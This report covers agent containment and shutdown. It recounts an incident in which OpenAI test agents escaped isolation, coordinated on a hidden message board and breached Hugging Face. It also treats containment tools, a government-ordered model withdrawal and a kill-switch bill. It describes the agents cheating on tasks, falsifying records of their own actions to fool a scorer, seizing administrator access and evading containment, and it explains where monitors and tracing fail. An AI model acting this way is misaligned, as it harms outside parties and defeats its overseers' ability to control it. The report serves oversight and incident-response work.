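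Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have rejected the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. It offers a standard setup for Claude Code so that the agent can work without asking for approval. Huang and Zhou similarly observe that the restricted workspace in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex CLI, makes its fully automatic mode possible.

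Anthropic replies that agents have become less likely to fail and more useful, so people give up more by not using them. It also treats a limit on damage as a condition for deployment. In April 2026, it decided against a general release of a powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the possible damage was too great, although the model's failure rate alone might not have ruled out a release.

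A practical reply is that many people deploy agents with or without a boundary. Lemkin and Crane both gave agents access to live data with little more than written instructions to protect it. For users like these, a boundary mostly reduces harm that would otherwise have happened. Even where a boundary leads people to use agents more, it can lower the worst possible loss, just as dividing a chemical stock makes the largest possible accident smaller.

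That reply works only while the boundary stays fixed. Anthropic acknowledges that the possible damage grows as agents gain capabilities and access, so the permission to take down an internal service is a larger risk that the company has accepted in exchange for higher productivity, rather than a tighter limit. The objection is strongest against developers who use a good safety record inside a narrow boundary as a reason to widen it, because that record is weak evidence of what an agent will do with more access.

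It also matters who bears the loss. If Claude takes down an internal service at Anthropic, most of the harm falls on the company that chose to take the risk. Neither the Philadelphia police nor the car rental companies that used PocketOS had made such a choice. A developer deciding how much access to give an agent should set a lower limit on damage to outsiders than on damage to itself, and should have to show that the limit holds before giving the agent more access.

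## Stopping a fault that spreads between AI agents: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Limiting one agent's access gives less protection when many agents share a service, because each agent can pass what it finds to the others. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had paused its cybersecurity tests a few days earlier and then restarted them.

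### From the first warning to containment

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. But they all shared an internal service that supplied software packages, and from May some of them used it to leave messages for one another. Most of the agents in the July attack ran a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. About 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards reduced for the test.

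The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to the message board but let the run continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the shared service offline after heavy use by agents makes it fail |
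| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume with a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and create a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert arrives at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI begins stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach and blocks the test from running |

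OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and two days later members of Congress cited the incident when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These estimates come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study by staff of METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations. They are approximate, partly because the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to analyze the records. At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging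 Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted on the message board. If the growth rate was steady, that number doubled about every half hour. Growth then slowed, and only 23 more agents posted in the next three hours. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board joined the attack on Hugging Face once it was under way.

### Which delay mattered most

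Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting and containment, but a faster response would have helped Hugging Face much more at some points than at others.

| Delay | Length | What a faster response could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| First sighting to the 5 July response | About 40 days | Whether OpenAI restarted the tests |
| 27 June alert to taking the service offline | 8 days | How long the earlier runs continued |
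| Renewed internet access to the first breach of Hugging Face | 3 days | Whether the breach happened |
| First breach to OpenAI's next alert | 8 days | How far the breach went, but only until 13 July |
| Alert to stopping the first runs | 5.5 hours | Damage to OpenAI's own systems |

Hugging Face had already locked the agents out by 13 July, so OpenAI could do little after that to reduce the damage there. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach about a week after it happened. Its slow detection mainly harmed OpenAI itself. Between the 19 July alert and the first stops, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud systems. These included credentials from its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

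The first delay was probably the most important. An internal team had seen agents using the message board in May, but the leaders of the 5 July response did not know about it or did not understand its significance. They treated the incident as a compromised service that needed repair. If they had known that agents had been working together and reaching the internet for weeks, they would have had good reason not to restart the tests two days later.

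But knowing about the board might not have been enough. The staff who handled the 27 June alert had found the board and still advised that the run did not need to stop. They also needed a rule for when to stop. OpenAI has since introduced one, which it describes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

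OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which checks the reasoning that models write down as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That result may overstate how well the monitoring would catch something new, because OpenAI refined its methods using knowledge of this incident. OpenAI aims to notify staff within half an hour of detecting a problem, and under the new rule, they have another half hour to decide. With a day's warning, a shutdown within that hour would have been soon enough to protect Hugging Face, although the number of agents on the board could have quadrupled in that time. OpenAI's eventual goal is fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

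### Why the first stop did not hold

In early July, OpenAI removed the shared credentials from new runs, blocked the route that agents had used to gain administrator access, and rebuilt the service. The rebuild erased the agents' messages as a side effect, but no part of the repair was designed to keep agents from communicating.

The conditions that led to the problem remained. All the agents still used one service. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, some of which may be impossible, and agents given such tasks tended to look for ways to cheat. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The research model had also been trained while the earlier board and internet access were available. The day after the tests resumed, new agents found another way to leave messages.

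A second stop seems to have happened by accident. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents still downloaded Hugging Face's private code about a day later.

Agents can also leave behind material that outlasts them. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had stored in the shared service and used it to regain administrator access. As part of its response on 20 July, OpenAI therefore disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

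By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported that everything using the research model's family was shut down. They later found one more version still running and stopped it on 29 July. A company can't shut down copies it doesn't know about, so it needs an up-to-date list of what is running and where.

The longer stop delayed OpenAI's work. The company paused part of the training of its latest models, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August. But a short pause that leaves the cause in place can do more harm in the end, especially if outsiders bear the damage.

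### Permissions that can only shrink

Agents often create sub-agents and give them part of a task. With nested permissions, a sub-agent can never access more than the agent that created it can. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) turns this into a mathematical guarantee.

Each agent has a list of resources it may use, and each resource has a score between 0 and 1 for how much damage its misuse could do. The agent also has a damage budget, which it uses up as it acts. The resources it can still reach are:

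reach = {resources in its scope with score ≤ budget − amount used}

When an agent creates a sub-agent, software outside the AI model sets the sub-agent's scope to only those resources that both the parent's scope and the sub-agent's role allow. The sub-agent's budget can't be larger than the parent's, and the amount already used carries over.

Suppose a parent agent may use a calendar (score 0.1), a customer list (0.4) and a payment system (0.8). It has used 0.2 of its 0.7 budget, so it can now reach only resources scored 0.5 or below, the calendar and the customer list. It creates a sub-agent whose role allows the calendar and the payment system. Both are in the parent's scope, but the payment system's score exceeds the remaining budget, so the sub-agent can reach only the calendar.

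The same proof applies at every level. Taking the overlap of two lists can't add a resource, and the remaining budget can't grow if the limit doesn't rise and past use carries over. A sub-agent's reach therefore stays within its parent's. This guarantee covers only one line of descent, so it doesn't limit the combined damage of ten sub-agents with the same parent unless their actions all count against a shared budget.

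Muruaga's system also blocks dangerous combinations of permitted actions. An agent might be allowed to read confidential documents and to send email, but not to do both in the same session. Muruaga tested the system by inserting harmful actions directly into agents' work, so that the test did not rely on a model to resist manipulation. On one benchmark, successful data theft fell from 75–100% to zero. Destructive actions fell from 38.6% to 4.0%. The protection also reduced agents' performance on legitimate tasks, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other.

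The theorem does not cover whether the information an agent acts on is true. Suppose a planning agent writes a false schedule, and a second agent reads it and switches on a lamp at the wrong time. The error spreads even though neither agent exceeds its permissions, since the second agent is allowed to read the schedule and control the lamp.

Similarly, OpenAI's agents set up the first message board using credentials that OpenAI had given them for the shared service. Muruaga assumes that an attacker controls only one member of the chain, cannot compromise the software that enforces permissions, and cannot act across separate sessions. But in July, hundreds of agents in separate runs worked together, and some gained control of the service they shared.

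### Tracing a fault from agent to agent

To stop bad information from spreading, an operator has to know which agents have already read it. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks this. Every message, file and outside action passes through a program on each computer that logs what each agent received. If an agent does not declare which inputs it used, the program records all of them as used.

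When an alert identifies a faulty output, Airlock traces that output forward through the log. It marks an agent as tainted if the agent read the faulty output or read something from an agent that was already tainted. Work that an agent passed on before becoming tainted stays clean.

Airlock can then pause every tainted agent and hold back its output, which Zhan and colleagues call full quarantine. Alternatively, it can look for the set of links to cut that would block every path from tainted information to a harmful action while stopping the least healthy work, as estimated for each link. For example, if a tainted assistant answers questions and controls a lamp, revoking its access to the lamp usually stops less healthy work than pausing it altogether. If another agent has read the assistant's notes and can control the same lamp, Airlock has to cut that route too.

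A cut is useful only if it takes effect before the harmful action. Airlock counts a cut only if

current time + safety margin + control delay < time of the action

With the default margin of 50 milliseconds and delay of 400 milliseconds, a cut counts as stopping an action only if the action is more than 450 milliseconds away. The deadline matters most when control signals are slow. In tests with delays of up to four seconds, a version that ignored deadlines let a harmful action through in one run, while the full version let none through.

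Because agents keep working while this happens, Airlock can begin by blocking more than it needs to. Once every computer involved has confirmed the blocks and sent its log, Airlock removes any blocks that prove unnecessary. Zhan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no tainted action of a protected kind can take place after that confirmation. Confirmation took a median of 0.18 seconds in their main tests.

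### The smart-home test

One test used a simulated smart-home service, with simple programs in place of AI models. A planner gave an assistant a schedule with a false entry. The assistant answered users' questions and controlled a desk lamp, while a separate automation agent controlled two other devices without reading the schedule. The table shows average results when the alert came late, 15 seconds after the assistant had started work. By then, about seven wrong lamp commands had gone through.

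| Response to the late alert | Further wrong lamp commands | Answers based on bad data | Correct answers | Automation commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 0 | 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule | 13 | 33 | 0 | 10 |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, cheapest cut | 0 | about 33 | 0 | 10 |

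Blocking the schedule had no effect because the assistant had already read it. Stopping the team prevented all 13 wrong commands but ended the assistant's service. Both versions of Airlock also prevented all 13 but kept the automation running.

This is weaker evidence for tracing than it appears, because stopping the team also kept the automation running and did exactly as well as full quarantine on these measures. The least disruptive cut let the assistant keep answering, but all its answers relied on bad data, so users might have been better off without them. Neither version of Airlock repairs an agent's memory.

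When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, simply blocking the schedule worked best. It prevented every wrong lamp command and left all 45 answers correct. Airlock also prevented every wrong command but averaged only nine correct answers, because in most runs its block arrived just after the assistant had read the schedule.

The advantage of tracing was clearer in a test with real lamps, several AI models and a false booking in a shared calendar. Both versions of Airlock prevented every wrong action after the alert. Full quarantine stopped the assistant from answering at all, whereas the least disruptive cut let it answer five of six questions correctly, because only one was about the room with the false booking.

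It also did better in 54 runs of larger workflows, where bad information often crossed from one team to another.

| Response | Runs with no harmful action after the alert | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Block the faulty output | 3 of 54 | 100% |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 15 of 54 | 99% |
| Stop all later tasks that could be affected | 54 of 54 | 38% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 54 of 54 | 83% |
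| Airlock, cheapest cut | 54 of 54 | 100% |

Quarantine is probably the better default, because in most cases it performed about as well as the minimum cut with fewer than half as many control messages. But when the fault spread rapidly, the minimum cut was much better, keeping 100% of healthy work compared with 54% for quarantine.

Rolling back the whole workflow was a poor substitute. LangGraph, a widely used tool for building agents, can return to a checkpoint from before the fault and run everything again. This prevented harmful actions, but it redid all but 16% of the healthy work and repeated 25 actions in the outside world. Such repeats can do harm if the action is a payment rather than a lamp command.

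### What Airlock assumes

Zhan and colleagues test Airlock against faults that do not adapt to evade it, such as outdated data or a misled agent. The July agents were a harder case. Wijk and colleagues found falsified records of the agent's own actions in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. These all appeared to be small trials, and the agents' written reasoning suggests they wanted to fool the test's automated scorer, not human investigators. Airlock keeps its log outside the agents, which should make falsification harder, but it relies on agents being unable to take over the logging and control programs. It also relies on all communication passing through those programs, but some of the July agents exchanged files through outside services.

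Airlock also needs an alert that correctly identifies the source of the fault. In the main tests, the researchers supplied one, usually within seconds. Airlock has its own detectors for agents that exceed their permissions or time limits, and these caught 35 of 36 such faults, but a false schedule breaks neither kind of limit. In July, OpenAI took days to notice the problem and decide what to do, and faster tracing would not have shortened that delay.

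A shared message board could make tracing much less selective. Some of the July agents read about the attack and declined to take part, but tracing would have marked them as tainted along with the agents that joined. If nearly every agent has read the same board, quarantine means stopping nearly all of them. The least disruptive cut might still spare work that could not lead to a harmful action.

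Airlock also works less well with more agents. When Zhan and colleagues ran 63 agents across 63 simulated sites, the central log fell 52 to 91 seconds behind. Only one of 22 runs at this scale avoided harmful actions after the alert. Airlock correctly did not declare the fault contained, but it could not stop actions that happened before the log caught up. The July board had far more agents, about 1,200. Splitting the log between several computers might help, but Zhan and colleagues leave that for future work.

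### Shutting down a group of agents

If an operator can't tell which agents a fault has reached, stopping the whole group may be the safest choice. When agents create sub-agents, the shutdown has to reach all of them, or some will keep running after the original agent has stopped. One way to do this is to make each sub-agent's permissions depend on its parent's, so that revoking the parent's permissions also revokes those of all its descendants.

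In July, stopping the main coordinator and its descendants would have left most of the other agents running, because the agents belonged to separate runs that OpenAI had launched and met through the message board. OpenAI is building tools that can halt every run of a particular test or type of agent across the company.

Time limits can stop agents even when nobody notices a problem. The software underlying Airlock gives an agent permission to work for a limited time, called a lease, and ends the task if the lease runs out. A shorter lease gives a faulty agent less time to do damage but may interrupt useful long tasks.

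Limiting each agent may not stop what the agents are doing together. The agent that started the July message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newer agent then coordinated hundreds of others. To prevent such handovers, an operator would also have to erase or isolate shared storage when a run ends.

A population cap limits how many agents can run at once. If each agent can create five sub-agents, three levels below the first agent can bring the total to 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156. Allowing only two levels reduces it to 31. Agents could also create sub-agents repeatedly over time, so a cap on the total is safer than a cap on levels alone. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for Australia's industry department, warns of agent populations that replicate and of activity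 that overwhelms human oversight. A population cap addresses both risks but slows the work.

OpenAI itself had launched tens of thousands of agents, so a cap on sub-agents alone would not have prevented the July incident. OpenAI could instead have given each group of 100 agents its own copy of the shared service. A message board on one copy would then have reached at most 100 agents, unless they found a route to another copy. Running many copies takes more work, and a flaw in all of them could still let several groups out.

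These controls are easiest to use when one organization runs every agent. Reid and colleagues distinguish that situation from shared environments with agreed rules and from open environments where no central authority governs the agents. The organization that deployed an agent has less control over what happens in a shared environment, and the least in an open one.

The July incident crossed that boundary when the agents reached Hugging Face. Hugging Face could lock the agents out, but only OpenAI could shut them down, and OpenAI did not know what they had done. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. Three days later, the two companies compared stolen credentials and found they matched. The name of an OpenAI server had also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. A reliable way to identify which company runs an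 agent, with an emergency contact there, could have let Hugging Face ask for a shutdown during the attack.

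## Switching off a widely used AI model: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and the AI Kill Switch Act

When OpenAI stopped its agents in July 2026, it mostly delayed its own research. Withdrawing a model that the public uses also interrupts the work of customers who had no part in the decision. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model, on the US government's orders, three days after releasing it.

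A withdrawal does the least harm when it is a graceful shutdown, which means stopping a system in a sequence and at a pace that keeps the people and systems that depend on it safe. A fallback, a simpler or older system that takes over, also helps. Anthropic had a good fallback, but under the order it had little chance to shut the model down gracefully.

### An order about foreigners that reached everyone

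Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against such uses, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. The ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately. Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

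To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have needed proof of citizenship from all its customers and from people who use Claude through other companies' software, whom it may not be able to identify. Those companies would have had the same problem with their own staff. The law firm Steptoe, in *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, suggests that global firms might have to base access to tools on citizenship rather than role.

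Nationality was also a poor guide to the danger, because an American criminal could misuse the model as easily as a foreign one.

Times below are US Eastern. The status notice comes from IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). The software developer Willison (2026) recorded the cut-off with a program that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute until it stopped responding.

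| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the order |
| 12 June, 8:50 pm | Its status page announces the suspension |
| 12 June, 9:01 pm | Willison can still use Fable 5 |
| 12 June, 9:59 pm | Willison's programmed requests start to fail |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

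### Sessions that ended with an error

Willison lost access more than four and a half hours after the order arrived and over an hour after the public notice. Customers who saw the notice may have had time to save their work, but it described the suspension as already in effect, so it was a poor warning.

New sessions in Anthropic's apps ran on the user's default model or on Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, according to *Suspending Fable 5 access*. Existing Fable 5 sessions ended with an error. Requests from customers' programs also failed, with a message to use Opus 4.8. The withdrawal also affected companies that resell access. Amazon's cloud service revoked Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users in all regions at Anthropic's request, according to its notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Vercel, which gives developers a single connection to many models, wrote in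 *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know whether Fable 5 would return.

When a model is switched off, someone chatting with it can start a new conversation, but an agent stopped halfway through moving a company's records may leave some in the old system and some in the new one. A graceful shutdown would first stop accepting new tasks, then let running ones reach a safe stopping point and save their progress before handing over to the fallback.

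Anthropic could perhaps have switched customers' programs to Opus 4.8 automatically. It already sent some sensitive Fable 5 requests there, according to *Fable 5 and the Friday Night Shutdown*. But a silent switch might produce worse answers that nobody notices for weeks, while an error at least lets developers know that something has changed. A sensible compromise is to let customers choose a fallback in advance and to label each answer with the model that produced it.

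Customers can build the switch into their own programs. The developer tokenmixai points out in *I Checked Why Claude Fable 5 Was Suspended 4 Days After Launch* that many programs retry after an error, which works for a brief outage but not for a legal ban. tokenmixai recommends that they instead stop calling the suspended model, send the work elsewhere and record which model did it. This advice benefits tokenmixai's employer, which sells access to several developers' models. Finding every affected program can be harder than changing it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to look for indirect connections as well, such as a sales tool that uses Claude in the background.

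### How well Opus 4.8 filled the gap

Opus 4.8 stayed on sale throughout. By tokenmixai's figures, a task that cost $2 on Fable 5 cost $1 on Opus 4.8. On 17 June, Opus 4.8 returned an unusual number of errors for 42 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), and Anthropic reported another episode later that day. Neither notice links the errors to the withdrawal, and they may be unrelated. Still, a fallback needs enough spare capacity for everyone who might suddenly switch to it.

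Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but did not report in its two statements how many people were using it, how many sessions ended or how much work customers lost. Individual accounts are a poor substitute for these figures. In *America Switched Off My AI* (2026), for example, a paying customer in South Africa describes opening Claude Code to test Fable 5 and finding the model no longer available.

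The harm was probably modest for most customers, because the model was three days old and few could have come to depend on it. A calculation shows how much a fallback can reduce the harm to customers who do depend on a model. Suppose a model is unavailable for 18 days, about as long as Fable 5 was, and the fallback is 90% as useful.

| Response | Loss, in days of full service |
|---|---|
| No fallback | 18 |
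| Staff switch to the fallback after one day | 2.7 |
| Programs switch automatically | 1.8 |

In a long withdrawal, the quality of the fallback matters more than the speed of the switch. If the fallback were only half as useful, even an immediate switch would leave a loss of nine days.

Opus 4.8 would have been much less help if the government had banned all of Anthropic's models. A business that wants protection against that needs a fallback model from another developer.

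### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. The jailbroken Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The government feared that hostile actors could use jailbreaks to misuse the models, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *Fable 5 and the Friday Night Shutdown* summarizes an account by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that they imposed export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted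 requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

Anthropic's warnings made the government's concern more credible. The company had argued that an earlier version of Mythos was too dangerous to release broadly, and Fable 5 gave the public the same underlying abilities behind safeguards. Anthropic also expected that somebody would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. If officials thought Amazon's discovery might lead to one, they had a reason to act before anyone got hurt.

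Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. In its later tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration code, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, developers could hardly release any new models. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but said they should do so through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

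If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did very little to keep this ability from attackers, who could have used another model. Opus 4.8, the fallback, was among the models that found the vulnerabilities. But the tests covered only what the Amazon researchers had unlocked, so they could not show what a more determined attacker might have got from Fable 5 that no other public model could provide.

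The dispute ended with a much narrower measure. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and sends those requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic made security commitments, including giving the government earlier access to powerful new models.

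Training and testing the classifier took time, so Anthropic could not have offered it on the evening of 12 June. But if Anthropic had prepared a switch in advance that turned off only Fable 5's cybersecurity work, using it might have met the government's concern without affecting most customers.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down AI models in certain emergencies (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face breach, but the House text (*AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026) is dated 13 July, before the breach became public.

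The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at current cloud prices. It applies to companies that run such a system, or build one into their own product, and offer it to others. It covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The revenue test could leave out the newest models. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If the test applies to each model separately, no model would be covered in its first calendar year, but if it applies to all of a company's large models together, Anthropic could qualify through its older ones. The computing threshold could also miss more models over time as computing gets cheaper. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update both definitions within 90 days and then every year, and could fix these problems then.

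An event counts as an incident only if it happens outside structured testing. The definition covers an AI system interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, or hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. It also covers unintended behavior that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

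Only the category for deaths and economic damage requires a minimum amount of harm. Under a literal reading, an agent that hid one trivial mistake from a monitor would have caused an incident, although the Secretary's response would have to be proportionate.

It is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face would have counted. OpenAI could argue that the agents were taking part in a structured test. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it or trying to make it misbehave) as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The dispute over Fable 5 would probably not have counted, because the concern was that people might misuse the model, not that it was pursuing goals of its own. The bill would not limit export controls, so a future government could still use them as the government did in June.

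The Secretary would have to make rules requiring some measures, but would only have to consider others.

| Measure | Status in the bill |
|---|---|
| Be able to stop a model from running | Required |
| Be able to end users' access | Required |
| Be able to suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use | Required |
| Be able to shut the model down | Required |
| Report an incident within 15 days of learning of it | Required |
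| Slow a model down, or limit access or computing power | For the Secretary to consider |
| Disable one of its capabilities | For the Secretary to consider |
| Move dependent work to a backup or an earlier version | For the Secretary to consider |

According to the sponsors' summary, a press release from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu (2026), developers would have to be able to throttle a model, or slow it down. But the bill itself would let the Secretary leave throttling out of the rules after considering it. The same is true of moving users to a fallback, which would probably do more than any other measure on the list to protect people during a shutdown.

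After deciding that an incident has occurred, the Secretary could order any proportionate action. That might include a move to a fallback, but a company that had not already built one could not do so in time. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure, but the section on emergency orders does not repeat this duty.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its usage records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Preserving the weights would let the company restore the model later. But the bill does not require warning before the shutdown, so sessions could end as abruptly as they did in June.

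The reporting deadline is too long to limit the damage from a fast incident. The agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, and a company could take five times as long to report a similar attack. The government would have to learn about the attack another way or rely on the company to act on its own.

### Appeals, penalties and the bill's prospects

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would therefore have an answer within about a week, much sooner than Fable 5 returned, but that answer would come from the official who had issued the order. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill gives customers no appeal of their own.

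Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that earned more than $20 million a day ($7.3 billion a year) from a model could lose more revenue by obeying an order than it would pay in fines. The government could still ask a court to enforce the order.

The bill was still a proposal in late November 2026. Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it in the lame duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress in January 2027, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If it does not pass by then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

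The EU AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission a related power, which is to ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Under the timetable legislators adopted that year, duties for providers of new models begin in August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers begin only in August 2026, so it could not yet use this power when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

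The European approach is better suited to a lasting problem than to an emergency. The Commission can evaluate a model and discuss remedies with its provider before requesting a measure, and the EU AI Act sets no deadline in hours for a shutdown. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, equal to 15 days of fines at the American bill's highest rate.

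Withdrawal works only while the developer controls the copies. The American bill requires the Secretary to consider how companies distribute their models' weights, but a developer ordered to withdraw an open-weight model cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

### Automatic breakers for accidents, escalation against resistance

A shutdown also has to suit what has gone wrong. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes between accidents and an AI that deliberately works against human control. Its framework is about catastrophes far more serious than anything that happened in June or July 2026, in which regaining control would be extremely costly.

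In an accident, such as AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow, breaking the connections between the systems ends the danger. Automatic circuit breakers suit such accidents because they act quickly and are easy to reset. An AI that resists may adapt to each countermeasure, so officials should escalate in deliberate steps and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

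| | Accident | AI that resists |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest response | Automatic kill switches, isolated workspaces, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems |
| Larger response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, limits on computing | Cutting networks, denying access to computing |
| Largest response | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production |
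| Return to normal | Quickly, after checks in a safe mode | Only after verification |

Stopping the system is not enough in either case, because some of the danger remains, as decay heat does in a reactor after shutdown. A company that restarts before removing the cause faces the same risk again, as OpenAI did when it resumed its tests on 7 July. An AI that resists might have hidden copies of itself that start running again when the restrictions end.

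It is hard to know which kind of incident has begun. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that this matters a great deal but does not explain how to tell. OpenAI's staff misread the situation in early July, when they thought they were only repairing a service. A cautious operator could stop the system first, as in an accident, but restart it only after the checks needed for an AI that resists. The wait is much easier to accept if customers have a good fallback.

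The two kinds of incident also call for different amounts of warning. After an accident, a few minutes' notice lets people save their work. An AI that resists shutdown could use the same few minutes to copy itself or damage the controls, as traders sell faster when they see a trading halt coming. A company could prepare for both by having agents save their progress regularly, so even a sudden stop would lose little work.

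Gruetzemacher wants a circuit breaker to disconnect the AI if the breaker itself fails. This is sensible for an experimental agent, but it could be dangerous for a system that helps to run a hospital if nothing else takes over. Similarly, valves that closed when the power failed probably blocked cooling at Fukushima.

Someone inside the company also needs the authority to order a stop. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) used published safety frameworks and other public documents to study how AI developers govern the AI agents they use internally. It found a named role with the authority to expand an agent's deployment, but none with the authority to reduce it. Companies may have assigned that authority privately. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to have the technical ability to stop a model, but not to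 name who may use it.

### Why preparation makes a shutdown more likely

Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they know society can cope with it. Food reserves, backup power and supplies of medicine would therefore reduce the risk from AI, even though they don't make AI itself safer.

A simple rule shows why. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, H the harm that a shutdown would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the shutdown. Shutting down is worthwhile on average if

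p × H > C, or p > C/H

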